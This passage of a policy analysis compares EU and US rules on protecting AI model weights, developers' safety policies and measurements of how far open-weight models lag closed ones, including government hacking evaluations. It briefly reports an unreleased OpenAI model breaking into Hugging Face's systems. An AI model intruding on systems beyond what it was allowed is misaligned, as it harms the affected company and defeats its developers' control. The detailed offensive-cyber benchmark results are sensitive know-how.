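### What does "inferior" mean?

Suppose a developer has a closed model, and anyone can download two open-weight models, A and B. Their scores in two dangerous fields are:

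| Model | Biology | Hacking | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model | 60 | 70 | 65 |
| Open-weight model A | 75 | 65 | 70 |
| Open-weight model B | 50 | 80 | 65 |

If "inferior" means inferior overall, the closed model is exempt because A has a higher average. If it means inferior in each field, the closed model isn't exempt, because A is worse at hacking and B is worse at biology. Yet a thief could download A for biology and B for hacking, and do better in both fields than with the closed model.

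Comparing the closed model with the best open-weight model in each field would fit the thief's situation better, and the closed model would then be exempt. But this reading is hard to reconcile with the phrase "at least one model", which suggests that a single open-weight model has to be superior.

Commitment 6 is meant to keep the systemic risks from theft acceptable, so it makes more sense to compare models only on the capabilities that affect those risks, such as help with biological weapons or hacking, than on every skill. If every skill counted, hardly any closed model would be exempt, because even a mediocre one may be the best at translating some minor language.

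The code doesn't specify a benchmark for this comparison or how much worse the closed model has to be. Scores also depend on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and fine-tuning that testers use to bring out what a model can do. A developer could make its own model look inferior by testing it without tools and testing the open-weight model with the best available tools. A gap of half a point may also be due to chance. If the two models tie, the closed model clearly isn't inferior, so the developer has to protect it, even though a thief could download an equally capable open-weight model.

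METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gives an example of a company safety framework that applies the security requirement to models that are "not inferior to those of at least one open-weight model". Taken literally, this covers nearly every model, since almost any closed model can match some old, weak open-weight one. METR presumably meant the code's test, which exempts a model if even one open-weight model is better.

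The company first judges whether the exemption applies. Under Commitment 7, it also reports to the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, on the model, its risks and the measures against them. The Office can therefore question the company's judgement, but the company may already have been relying on the exemption.

### Does a leaked model count?

Suppose thieves steal Kestrel, which scores 70, and put it on a file-sharing site where anyone can download it. On a literal reading of Commitment 6, its developer no longer has to protect it, and other companies no longer have to protect models weaker than Kestrel.

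This fits the reasoning about the thief's alternative, because a leaked model is as useful to a criminal as one its developer published. It also means that one company's bad security can lower the requirements for all the others. The text gives some support to a narrower reading. It pairs publication with secure deletion, which a developer does on purpose, so the drafters may have had only deliberate publication in mind. METR's version refers to open-weight models "available on the market", which doesn't describe a stolen file well.

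The Diffusion Rule used the word "published", which in US export law means, roughly, available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. A thief has no right to lift the developer's restrictions, so a leaked model was less likely to count as published under that rule.

Commitment 6 also has no notice period, so a company's duty could end on the day somebody releases a better open-weight model. The duty would return if the company trained its exempt model further and overtook the open-weight one, but by then the company may have dismantled its strong security. The same problem arises with a model in training, which starts out worse than any open-weight model and may pass the best of them halfway through.

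### Relative definitions of who is covered

The EU AI Act's rules on systemic risk cover models with "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models, whether open or closed. The word "recorded" suggests that a model can't serve as the reference if nobody outside the lab that built it has tested it.

The Act combines this moving definition with a fixed threshold. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. A developer can try to rebut the presumption. The Commission can amend the threshold as technology changes, and it can also designate a model that falls below it.

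A model that meets the definition by matching the most advanced models in the world can hardly be inferior to an open-weight one. The exemption in Commitment 6 therefore matters mainly for models that come under the Act through the compute presumption, and for models that were among the best when the Act first covered them but have since fallen behind. A developer of such a model might also argue that it no longer has high-impact capabilities. If the Commission agreed, the developer would be free of every duty that depends on systemic risk, not only the one about theft.

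The White House framework of August 2026 uses a vaguer comparison. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials previewed it to companies including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on 4 August. It provides for voluntary government reviews of advanced models before their release, which President Trump had called for in an executive order in June. Open-weight models were exempt, though officials were considering whether to include them.

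The government hadn't yet published the framework when *White House AI framework excludes open-weight models from federal security review* (Park, 2026) described its targets as "state-of-the-art" models that officials consider national security risks. Press accounts don't define "state-of-the-art", which could mean only the best model in the world or every model within some margin of it. A better model may appear later, but that matters less here than in a security rule because the review takes place once, before release.

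Exempting open-weight models is natural in a rule about theft, but this framework concerns review before release. Such a review is arguably more valuable for an open-weight model, since its developer can't recall it afterwards. Park instead objects that closed developers face 30-day reviews while DeepSeek and the makers of Kimi K3 can release models without any. The framework is voluntary, however, so closed developers could also decline the review.

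A 2024 report by the US agency NTIA recommended audits especially for closed models that are more capable than advanced open-weight ones, because they indicate what open-weight models will be able to do later. Under this proposal, a model's lead is a reason to examine it whether or not anyone is likely to steal it.

### The American and European tests side by side

| Rule | Reference model | Yardstick | Who judges | Duty that falls away |
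|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule (repealed) | Most advanced published model | Compute needed to match its benchmark scores | The company, using government guidance, or the Bureau of Industry and Security | Export licence and related security conditions |
| Commitment 6 of the EU code | Any better model that the public can download | Capabilities, with no specified test | The company first, then the AI Office | Protection against theft and unauthorised release |
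| AI Act, "high-impact capabilities" | Most advanced general-purpose models | Capabilities, with a presumption above 10^25 operations | The Commission, after hearing the developer | All duties tied to systemic risk |
| White House framework | Unclear | "State-of-the-art", undefined in press accounts | Federal officials | Voluntary review before release |

The first two tests can give opposite results for Heron. Its developer used 2 × 10^26 operations, but it scores 50, while the best open-weight model scores 58. If the most efficient published methods would need 1.5 × 10^26 operations to reach 58, the Diffusion Rule would have controlled Heron's weights, because its developer used more than that. Under Commitment 6, Heron is exempt if "inferior" means inferior overall.

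The results are reversed for Kestrel, which scores 70. Suppose its developer used secret methods to train it with only 1.2 × 10^26 operations. That is below the American threshold of 1.5 × 10^26, so its weights would have needed no licence. But Commitment 6 would require its developer to protect it, because no open-weight model is better.

The US government's own reasoning supports the European results, since a thief has good reason to want Kestrel and none to want Heron. But the American test was more predictable, because a developer can count operations before it has a model to test and can't lower the count by testing badly.

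The two rules also impose different duties. Under the Diffusion Rule, Heron's developer would have faced a presumption of denial if it had wanted to send the weights to a Brazilian company, but no requirements if it had kept them in California, even for a model far stronger than Kestrel. Commitment 6 applies wherever a signatory stores the weights of a model that it offers in Europe. If read field by field, it would also cover Heron if, despite its low overall score, Heron was better at hacking than any open-weight model.

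## What do developers' own safety policies say about rivals' models?

In their safety policies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have all promised or recommended some protection for model weights, but none ties it directly to a model's lead over the best open-weight model. They mention rivals mostly to explain when they might relax their safeguards or delay a model. Meta came closest to a frontier-relative trigger by asking whether a model would let people cause a catastrophe they otherwise couldn't. All except Meta can also use the EU code's exemption for models that an open-weight model has overtaken.

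### What makes a company protect its weights more strongly?

Most of these policies use absolute triggers based on dangerous capabilities.

| Company and date of policy | What triggers weight security | Level of protection |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Serious help with chemical or biological weapons; automation of AI research | At least the company's existing "ASL-3" protections, plus research into stronger ones |
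| OpenAI, April 2025 | "High" or "Critical" capability in a dangerous field | A "High" standard that doesn't specify the attacker; a "Critical" standard to be defined later |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | "Critical capability levels" in several fields | Recommendations from about SL2 to about SL4 |
| Meta, February 2025 | Whether the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, with a lower tier for significant help | Access for a small group only, with protection against hacking |
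| xAI, August 2025 | No specific capability | Enough to stop a motivated attacker other than a state |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is the most detailed of these texts. It separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. If a model could significantly help someone with a basic technical education make a chemical or biological weapon, Anthropic promises to maintain ASL-3, a package of safeguards against misuse and theft. On its updates page, Anthropic (2026) describes some controls it planned for this package, such as requiring several people to approve access to the weights and planting fake weights to expose intruders. ASL-3 isn't meant to stop state programmes that specifically target the company.

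Anthropic recommends much stronger security for the industry than it promises itself. It thinks developers would probably need roughly SL4 security once a model can replace the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, but it promises only protection at least as strong as ASL-3. It also recommends SL4 for models that automate AI research, where it plans to fund ambitious security research. That research may lead to better protection, but promising to do it doesn't commit Anthropic to any level of security.

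In May 2025, Anthropic also narrowed ASL-3 by excluding sophisticated insiders from the attackers it has to withstand. Anthropic reasoned that the danger from weapons comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to result from a jailbreak (a trick for getting past a model's safeguards) than from theft. This is plausible if the thief keeps the model private, but an insider who publishes the weights also gives large numbers of people an unguarded model.

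### Comparing a model with its own predecessor

Anthropic used to have a different kind of relative trigger. The October 2024 version of its policy required it to test a model comprehensively after a fourfold increase in "effective compute" or six months of accumulated improvements made after training. Effective compute counts better training methods as if they were additional computing power. A developer that uses three times as much compute and trains three times as efficiently increases its effective compute ninefold.

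Suppose Kestrel's developer last tested a model trained with 10^26 operations. It trains the next one with twice as many operations and methods that are twice as efficient. Effective compute has risen fourfold, so a test is due. The test would be due whether Kestrel was the best model in the world or several years behind, because the calculation doesn't include rivals' models. A developer that was already ahead could increase its lead with a threefold increase in effective compute and not have to test until the six months were up.

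The multiple also triggered only testing. Security had to rise if the tests showed that the model had crossed an absolute threshold for dangerous capabilities.

Such a rule is about as easy to apply as a fixed compute threshold, and small increases in compute add up because the company measures from the last model it tested. But Anthropic had trouble working out how much more dangerous a given multiple of compute would make a model. An earlier version of its policy called for a sixfold safety buffer between current models and the thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic dropped this number in 2024 because it couldn't confidently predict how much capability the extra compute would bring.

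The current threshold for automated AI research still includes a comparison with the past. A company crosses it if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. A company also crosses it if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly in large part because AI is doing the research, and this seems likely to speed up progress further.

In Anthropic's example, if effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, doubling the pace means it grows 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year. The company compares the new pace with the pace it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest pace it has observed without such help over at least three generations of models.

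OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI research uses a similar comparison. A model can reach it by producing a generation's worth of improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time such progress took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. If all developers speed up together, they could all cross these thresholds without any of them having a lead.

### Clauses that could weaken protection

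In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its safety policy saying it may adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The clause could affect all of OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that the risks had changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

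The clause could weaken the security of model weights, because OpenAI counts security controls among the safeguards that dangerous models need. It could also weaken safeguards on use, such as filters for harmful requests, and lead OpenAI to release a model sooner, since under its *Preparedness Framework* the company doesn't deploy a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks.

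Suppose a rival offers a closed model that helps beginners with dangerous pathogens, and its filters hardly work. Strict filters at OpenAI then prevent less harm, because people can get this help from the rival. But a monitored service doesn't replace stolen weights, which a thief could use without monitoring. The rival's weak filters are therefore a better reason for OpenAI to relax its own filters than to relax its weight security.

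If the rival publishes its weights instead, thieves do have a comparable alternative. The promise to remain more protective then requires almost nothing of OpenAI's weight security, because the rival doesn't protect its weights at all. The main limit would be the condition about overall risk, since relaxing security could still add a lot of risk if OpenAI's model were much better than the published one. OpenAI doesn't specify how it would measure the difference.

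Fortune (2025) reported that critics noticed the clause at once. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues more broadly that the policy "isn't much of a commitment". The clause may not last in its present form, since OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). By then, OpenAI had concluded that its upcoming model Astra might have reached the critical threshold for hacking, and another of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

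Google DeepMind made a more general reservation in its 2025 framework. It described its measures as recommendations for the whole industry, which would protect society effectively only if all relevant organisations provided similar protection, and said its own adoption of them might depend on whether others did the same. The reservation covers safeguards on use as well as weight security, including the recommendation of about SL4 for when AI does nearly all AI research. It depends on other companies' protective measures, not their models' capabilities, so it would not require stronger security if Google DeepMind's best model went from one month ahead of its rivals to twelve.

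Until February 2026, Anthropic's safety policy had a clause much like OpenAI's. It allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards, including weight security, if another developer had passed a dangerous threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic reasoned that it would then be adding little to the risk. It promised to acknowledge the overall danger and to press the US government to act.

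In its current policy, Anthropic writes that how strong security needs to be depends on the most capable plausible attackers not bound by a credible safety regime. Companies under such a regime wouldn't have to treat each other as threats to their weights. An effective agreement among developers could therefore lower the security Anthropic recommends, even if its lead over the other companies stayed the same.

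The word "uniquely" in Meta's capability test implies a comparison with what people could do without the model. If an existing open-weight model already lets a small group carry out one of Meta's catastrophic scenarios, a new model with the same ability arguably doesn't uniquely enable that scenario, so it would need less protection under the test.

But the test doesn't depend only on a model's lead over other models. A model could be far ahead of every other one and still not meet the test's criteria, because it wouldn't enable a catastrophe. Technologies other than AI models might also count as alternatives. For models that met the criteria, Meta's main promise was to stop development, and the security measures applied to the models it was holding back.

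### Anthropic's promise to delay when it is ahead

Anthropic's earlier policy was much stricter about pausing. Anthropic described its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safety and security measures. That commitment did not depend on what rivals did, although a separate clause let Anthropic lower the measures it required.

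With Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, commitments that depend on competitors moved into an appendix of their own. In the current text, this appendix covers three situations:

1. Anthropic has developed, or will imminently develop, a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
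2. Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind. It will then delay as needed until its own safety measures are at least as good.
3. A competitor has introduced a much better safety measure that Anthropic could match at a similar cost. It will then make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

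"Highly capable" means the model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research, so the first promise applies only if the model has reached a fixed capability level and Anthropic has a lead. The promise also affects weight security indirectly, because the argument Anthropic would have to make follows its industry recommendations, which at this threshold include security at roughly SL4. If Anthropic were well ahead and couldn't reach about that level, it would have to delay.

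This is the closest Anthropic's policy comes to tying weight security to a model's lead, but it compares the model with a competitor's, whether or not anyone can download the competitor's. If a rival laboratory builds an equally capable closed model, Anthropic's duty to delay under the first promise ends. But a criminal group would still have to steal the rival's model to get it, so the group could gain as much as before from stealing Anthropic's.

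Because the first promise requires clear evidence of a lead, it doesn't apply if Anthropic doesn't know what its rivals are about to release, even if Anthropic is in fact far ahead. Neither promise to delay covers a close race in which one competitor is careless, since Anthropic then has no clear lead and not every competitor has strong safety measures.

*Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*, an article in The Indian Express, reported that Anthropic wouldn't stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released one at least as good. The policy doesn't go quite that far. Anthropic leaves itself free to continue in that case, but writes that it would strongly consider pausing even when the appendix doesn't require it.

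If the company goes ahead partly because others pose similar risks, its public risk report must also compare its models and safeguards with those of competitors and describe how the comparison affected the decision. If that reason plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report.

The first promise may soon matter. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing of 10 November 2026 in which Anthropic says it has met the threshold for automated research, based on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably hadn't met the threshold. The two statements are compatible, but they leave unclear whether a "highly capable" model is imminent. Even if it is, Anthropic would also need clear evidence that no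 competitor will soon have one for the promise to apply.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), evaluators with access to unpublished data judged it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed it. According to Zinner, METR calculated from the private report that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of the required 2, and most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed. Anthropic did not publish some of its forecasts, explaining that its redactions were meant to remove information that could help other developers go faster.

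### Does one company's restraint achieve little?

Anthropic justifies the change by citing a collective action problem, where everyone would be better off if all showed restraint but each loses by doing so alone. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace. The one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models and to influence the industry. Anthropic concedes that this situation hasn't arisen yet but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

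This argument is about pausing, and it applies less well to theft. Suppose five developers have equally capable closed models. Each model has a 10% chance of being stolen within a year, independently of the others, and strong security would cut that chance to 4%.

| Who adopts strong security | Chance that thieves get at least one model |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 41% |
| One developer | 37% |
| All five | 18% |

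All five developers together reduce the chance by about 22 percentage points, and one acting alone reduces it by 4, nearly a fifth of that. Acting alone achieves less if thieves who fail at one company move on to the next, and almost nothing if one of the other four publishes its model.

The argument is weakest for a company with a large lead. If its model is much better than the other four, a thief can't get the same capabilities by stealing one of those, however poorly they are secured. Strong security also helps the company keep its lead, so it benefits even if nobody else follows. But security measures can slow research, and a company that adopts them alone may fall behind. It therefore has a reason to want common rules, though its own protection is still useful until they exist.

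Critics of conditional promises reply that each company can cite the others as a reason not to act. Suppose two developers each promise strong security only if the other has it. The promises help keep strong security in place if both already have it, but if both start with weak security, neither has to improve and each can truthfully blame the other. It's also hard for a company to prove how secure it is without helping attackers, so even a careful developer may fail to convince its rivals.

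OpenAI's clause requires the company to remain more protective than the developer it cites, so two companies with the same clause couldn't keep lowering their safeguards by citing each other. Either could still drop to just above the level of a careless third company. Google DeepMind's more general reservation doesn't require it to remain more protective than other developers.

Some of the dispute over Anthropic's change is about trust. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who takes "significant responsibility" for the change, defends it by pointing out that Anthropic could always revise its policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if others didn't make similar ones. The post acknowledges that people could easily have thought Anthropic had made a binding promise to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. thezvi's blog post *Anthropic Responsible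 Scaling Policy v3* credits the company for announcing the change in advance but argues that it broke promises people had relied on, which makes future agreements harder because other companies have less reason to believe the next promise. Others may also ask why they should commit if Anthropic won't.

Anthropic's own theory of how it influences the industry lends this criticism some support. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive argues that responsible companies can start a "Race to the Top" (Amodei, 2026). He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practices. He thinks this works best for the company in the lead, although he admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. If a leader's example has that much influence, its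 decision to drop a commitment would influence rivals too.

There is some evidence that one developer's example can influence rivals' written policies. By Anthropic's own assessment, as thezvi recounts it, the company's first policy helped get OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write frameworks, and California and New York later wrote such frameworks into law. But writing a framework is much cheaper than reaching SL4, so this is weak evidence of whether rivals would copy expensive security.

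Anthropic still takes some steps alone. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the company will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve future AI, and may lengthen the delay later. A two-week delay matters much more to a company whose rivals are two weeks behind than to one that is months ahead.

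## How far behind are the best open-weight models?

Measurements from 2026 put the best open-weight models two to eight months behind the best closed ones. The range is this wide partly because the gap differs between fields such as hacking and mathematics. The rest of the variation comes from which tests researchers choose and how they convert scores into months.

### Points behind and months behind

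Researchers express the gap between the best closed and open-weight models in points or in time, as they do a single model's lead. A lead in months is a forecast, but the gap in time is how long ago a closed model first scored as high as the best open-weight model does now. If *C(t)* and *O(t)* are the best closed and open-weight scores on date *t*, the gap in points is *C(t) − O(t)*, and the gap in time is *t − t₀*, where *t₀* is the first date on which *C(t₀) ≥ O(t)*.

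In Kestrel's world, the best public closed model scores 74 and the best open-weight model scores 58. Suppose a closed model first reached 58 five months ago.

| What happens next | Gap in points | Gap in time |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 16 | 5 months |
| A company releases a closed model that scores 90 the next day | 32 | 5 months |
| Nobody releases a better model for three months | 16 | 8 months |

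A major closed-model release widens the gap in points but not the gap in time. The gap in time grows by one day each day until someone releases a better open-weight model.

The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka measured the gap between open-weight and closed models in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), using the Progress Index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 on the index.

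| Open-weight model | Score | Points behind | First closed model at that level | Days behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 337 | 31 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 93 |
| Ergo (Amazon) | 323 | 45 | Claude Fable 5 | 177 |

Closed developers took 84 days to get from Ergo's level to Kimi K3.1 Pro's, a difference of 14 points. They then gained another 31 points in at most 93 days. Because they gained points much faster in the autumn than in the summer, no fixed rate for converting points to days would fit both periods.

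The figure of 93 days is also easy to misread. According to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), the model reached that level "within 93 days", but it took less time. Moonshot began offering the model as a service on 23 October, 52 days after Fable 5.1 came out, and published the weights on 4 November, after 64 days. The other 29 days passed between the publication of the weights and Raschka's count. For someone deciding whether to steal a model or download one, the lag was 64 days, because the model could not be downloaded until the weights were published.

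EconoTimes also reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 46 or 47 on the Intelligence Index, another scale from the same firm, which puts it 11 to 12 points behind the leading closed models. Those points are not equivalent to the 93 days, because a point on the Intelligence Index means something different from a point on the Progress Index. The Intelligence Index combines nine current tests, while the Progress Index is a single scale for comparing models released years apart.

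Open-weight models' gap to the leader can also differ from their gap to other closed developers. At its launch, Kimi K3.1 Pro was ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026).

### The lag in general ability

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. In October 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had lagged by an average of three months, or about 7 points, over almost three years. For 1 January to 28 May 2026, it found an average lag of four months and a gap of 8 points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11).

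Epoch calculated the four-month figure by taking the best open-weight model available on each day and finding the latest date on which the best closed model wasn't clearly better. Benchmark scores depend partly on luck, so Epoch re-estimated the index many times from random samples of the results. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the closed model in at least 5% of these re-estimates.

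This rule favors open-weight models. When Epoch instead required the open-weight model's best estimate to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag rose to six months.

Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 shows why the choice of rule matters. It was released on 20 April 2026 and scores 151.6. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scores 153.5, so K2.6 was at least five months behind under the stricter rule. But K2.6's uncertainty range runs from 148 to 159, so under the generous rule it could count as level with Gemini 3 Pro or even with a newer model.

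Epoch thinks both figures may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers work harder at raising public scores. Closed developers also don't always release their best models, so outsiders can't test them.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the effect of private benchmarks in spring 2026. It compared DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, with American models in hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI chose its nine tests before it knew the results, and two of them used tasks that aren't public.

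On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. On CAISI's tests, it performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

Most of the difference came from a few tests. V4 Pro scored 96% or 97% on the three mathematics benchmarks, close to GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in another language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On a private set of abstract puzzles, V4 Pro scored 46% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%.

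Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, a newer open-weight model from China, performed about as well as GPT-5.2, which was six months older. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, which would put it at most two months behind. CAISI said GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding but found it significantly worse than Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

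These CAISI studies compare American models with Chinese ones rather than closed models with open-weight ones. This distinction makes little difference for these two models, because the leading American models were closed.

The shorter estimates of the lag in general ability tend to come from public benchmarks. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found GLM-5.2 only 3.4 months behind on a June 2026 version of the Intelligence Index, level with GPT-5.4. GLM-5.2 still scored 9 points below the leader, Claude Fable 5, which had come out a week before it.

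Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, estimated that the best open-weight models are 4.4 months behind, using METR's data on how long a task AI models can complete. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, from Tom's Hardware, notes that Mozilla campaigns for open models and that its technology chief called the report partly advocacy. But the estimate is close to Epoch's.

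All these comparisons assume that people can run the open-weight model. Kimi K3, the July 2026 predecessor of K3.1 Pro, is too big for one of Nvidia's standard eight-chip servers. According to a 2025 finding listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, models small enough for a home graphics card match the frontier within a year or less. A criminal with only a gaming computer would therefore have to use a small model that is up to a year behind the frontier, but he probably couldn't run a stolen frontier model either.

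### The lag in hacking

Among dangerous fields, the gap is easiest to measure in hacking, because a test can check whether an attack worked. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first comparison, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, in July 2026. It covers GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro and uses two kinds of test.

One kind is a set of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or breaking a cipher. The easiest need some technical background but little knowledge of security, and the eight hardest need more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, puts its lag behind Opus 4.6 at 4.3 months. DeepSeek V4 Pro was comparable to Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

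In the other kind, a model has to break into a simulated company network on its own. The main one, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path that would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been among the best hacking models even when it came out.

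AISI put the lag at four to seven months for GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at the time, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. DeepSeek V4 Pro lagged by more than seven months on the network attack.

AISI gives the network results less weight because it has fewer simulated networks than narrow tasks. A model may also get stuck on a network because it loses track of a long job, even if it has the hacking skill. AISI made no special effort to improve the open-weight models' performance, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

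The lag of about four months still leaves a large gap in test scores. CAISI matched GLM-5.2's overall hacking ability to that of Opus 4.6, which was four months older. But in April 2026, two months before GLM-5.2 came out, the closed models Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the biggest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever seen. On ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known browser flaws into working attacks, CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21%, GPT-5.5 41% and Mythos Preview 57%.

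Both results are correct, because the time measure goes back to February, before the jump. That measure doesn't show how long open-weight developers will need to repeat the jump, and AISI warns against reading it as a prediction.

Epoch AI measured the hacking gap again in October 2026, using a separate index. GLM-5.3, by then the leading open-weight model, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. A model that far behind can still do harm. Later that month, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users received the updates.

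### Why Kimi K3 received so many different lags

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and commentators soon judged it anywhere from level with the best American models to half a year behind. According to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, Kimi K3 took first place on the coding leaderboard of Arena, a site where users vote on which model's answer is better. Axios concluded that China had "erased America's AI lead", but thezvi rejects that claim in *On Kimi K3* because it rested on Arena alone.

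Other estimates were less dramatic. Raschka put K3 at 95 days behind when its weights came out. According to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*, Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, likened its performance in coding sessions to that of the best public models of the first quarter of 2026. That would make it roughly three and a half to six and a half months behind. thezvi estimated a gap of at least four months, with a median guess of six.

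The most extreme estimate is due to the choice of test. Arena's voters judge whether they like a result. Their votes are useful to a company choosing a coding assistant, but they are weak evidence of whether the model could carry out a 32-step attack.

Developers can also let a model work longer on each problem, which usually raises its score and its cost. thezvi points out that Moonshot scored K3 at maximum effort on every benchmark, and that K3 typically generated far more text per task than Fable or GPT-5.6 Sol did in similar tests. Artificial Analysis found that K3 cost $0.94 per task on average, nearly as much as Sol at $1.04. The wording of a prompt can also change the score. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower in mathematics without a prompt that Z.ai had supplied.

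It isn't clear whether a fair comparison should give each model the same amount of text or the same amount of money. AISI gave every model the same limit on generated text, but at list prices a full network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could run DeepSeek's model about 70 times for the price of one run with Opus. Repeated runs help most when the model occasionally succeeds, and less when it always gets stuck at the same step.

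Developers can also tune a model to well-known benchmarks, for example by training it on similar problems. Its scores then rise faster than its usefulness on unfamiliar work. thezvi suspects this happened with K3. The clearest evidence that the effect can be large is the difference between the two-month and eight-month estimates of how far DeepSeek V4 Pro trails. Part of that difference may have a more innocent cause, since DeepSeek could have reported the tests on which its model happened to do well.

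K3's skills were also uneven. UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested its hacking skills and reported the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| Flaws exploited to take full control, out of 41 | Not given | 0 | 20 on average |
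| Average step reached in "The Last Ones", out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

K3 completed none of the most serious browser attacks in the same month that it led Arena's coding leaderboard. It finished the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models finished it in six and seven. If K3's true success rate is 10% and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. But in a real network, failed attempts could alert the defenders, which the simulation doesn't model.

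The assessment is preliminary, and K3's overall hacking estimate is based on ExploitBench alone. Small differences in ExploitBench scores may not mean much, since GLM-5.2 scored 24% in this assessment but 21% in CAISI's own assessment two weeks earlier.

Kimi K3.1 Pro may be even more uneven across abilities. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot says it deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits before releasing the weights. The model's lag in hacking could therefore be much longer than its 64-day lag in general ability, unless someone trains the skill back in.

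### How much of the catching up is distillation?

Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, can shorten the lag. But developers can't distill a closed model until they can use it, and distillation alone is unlikely to produce a better model than the original.

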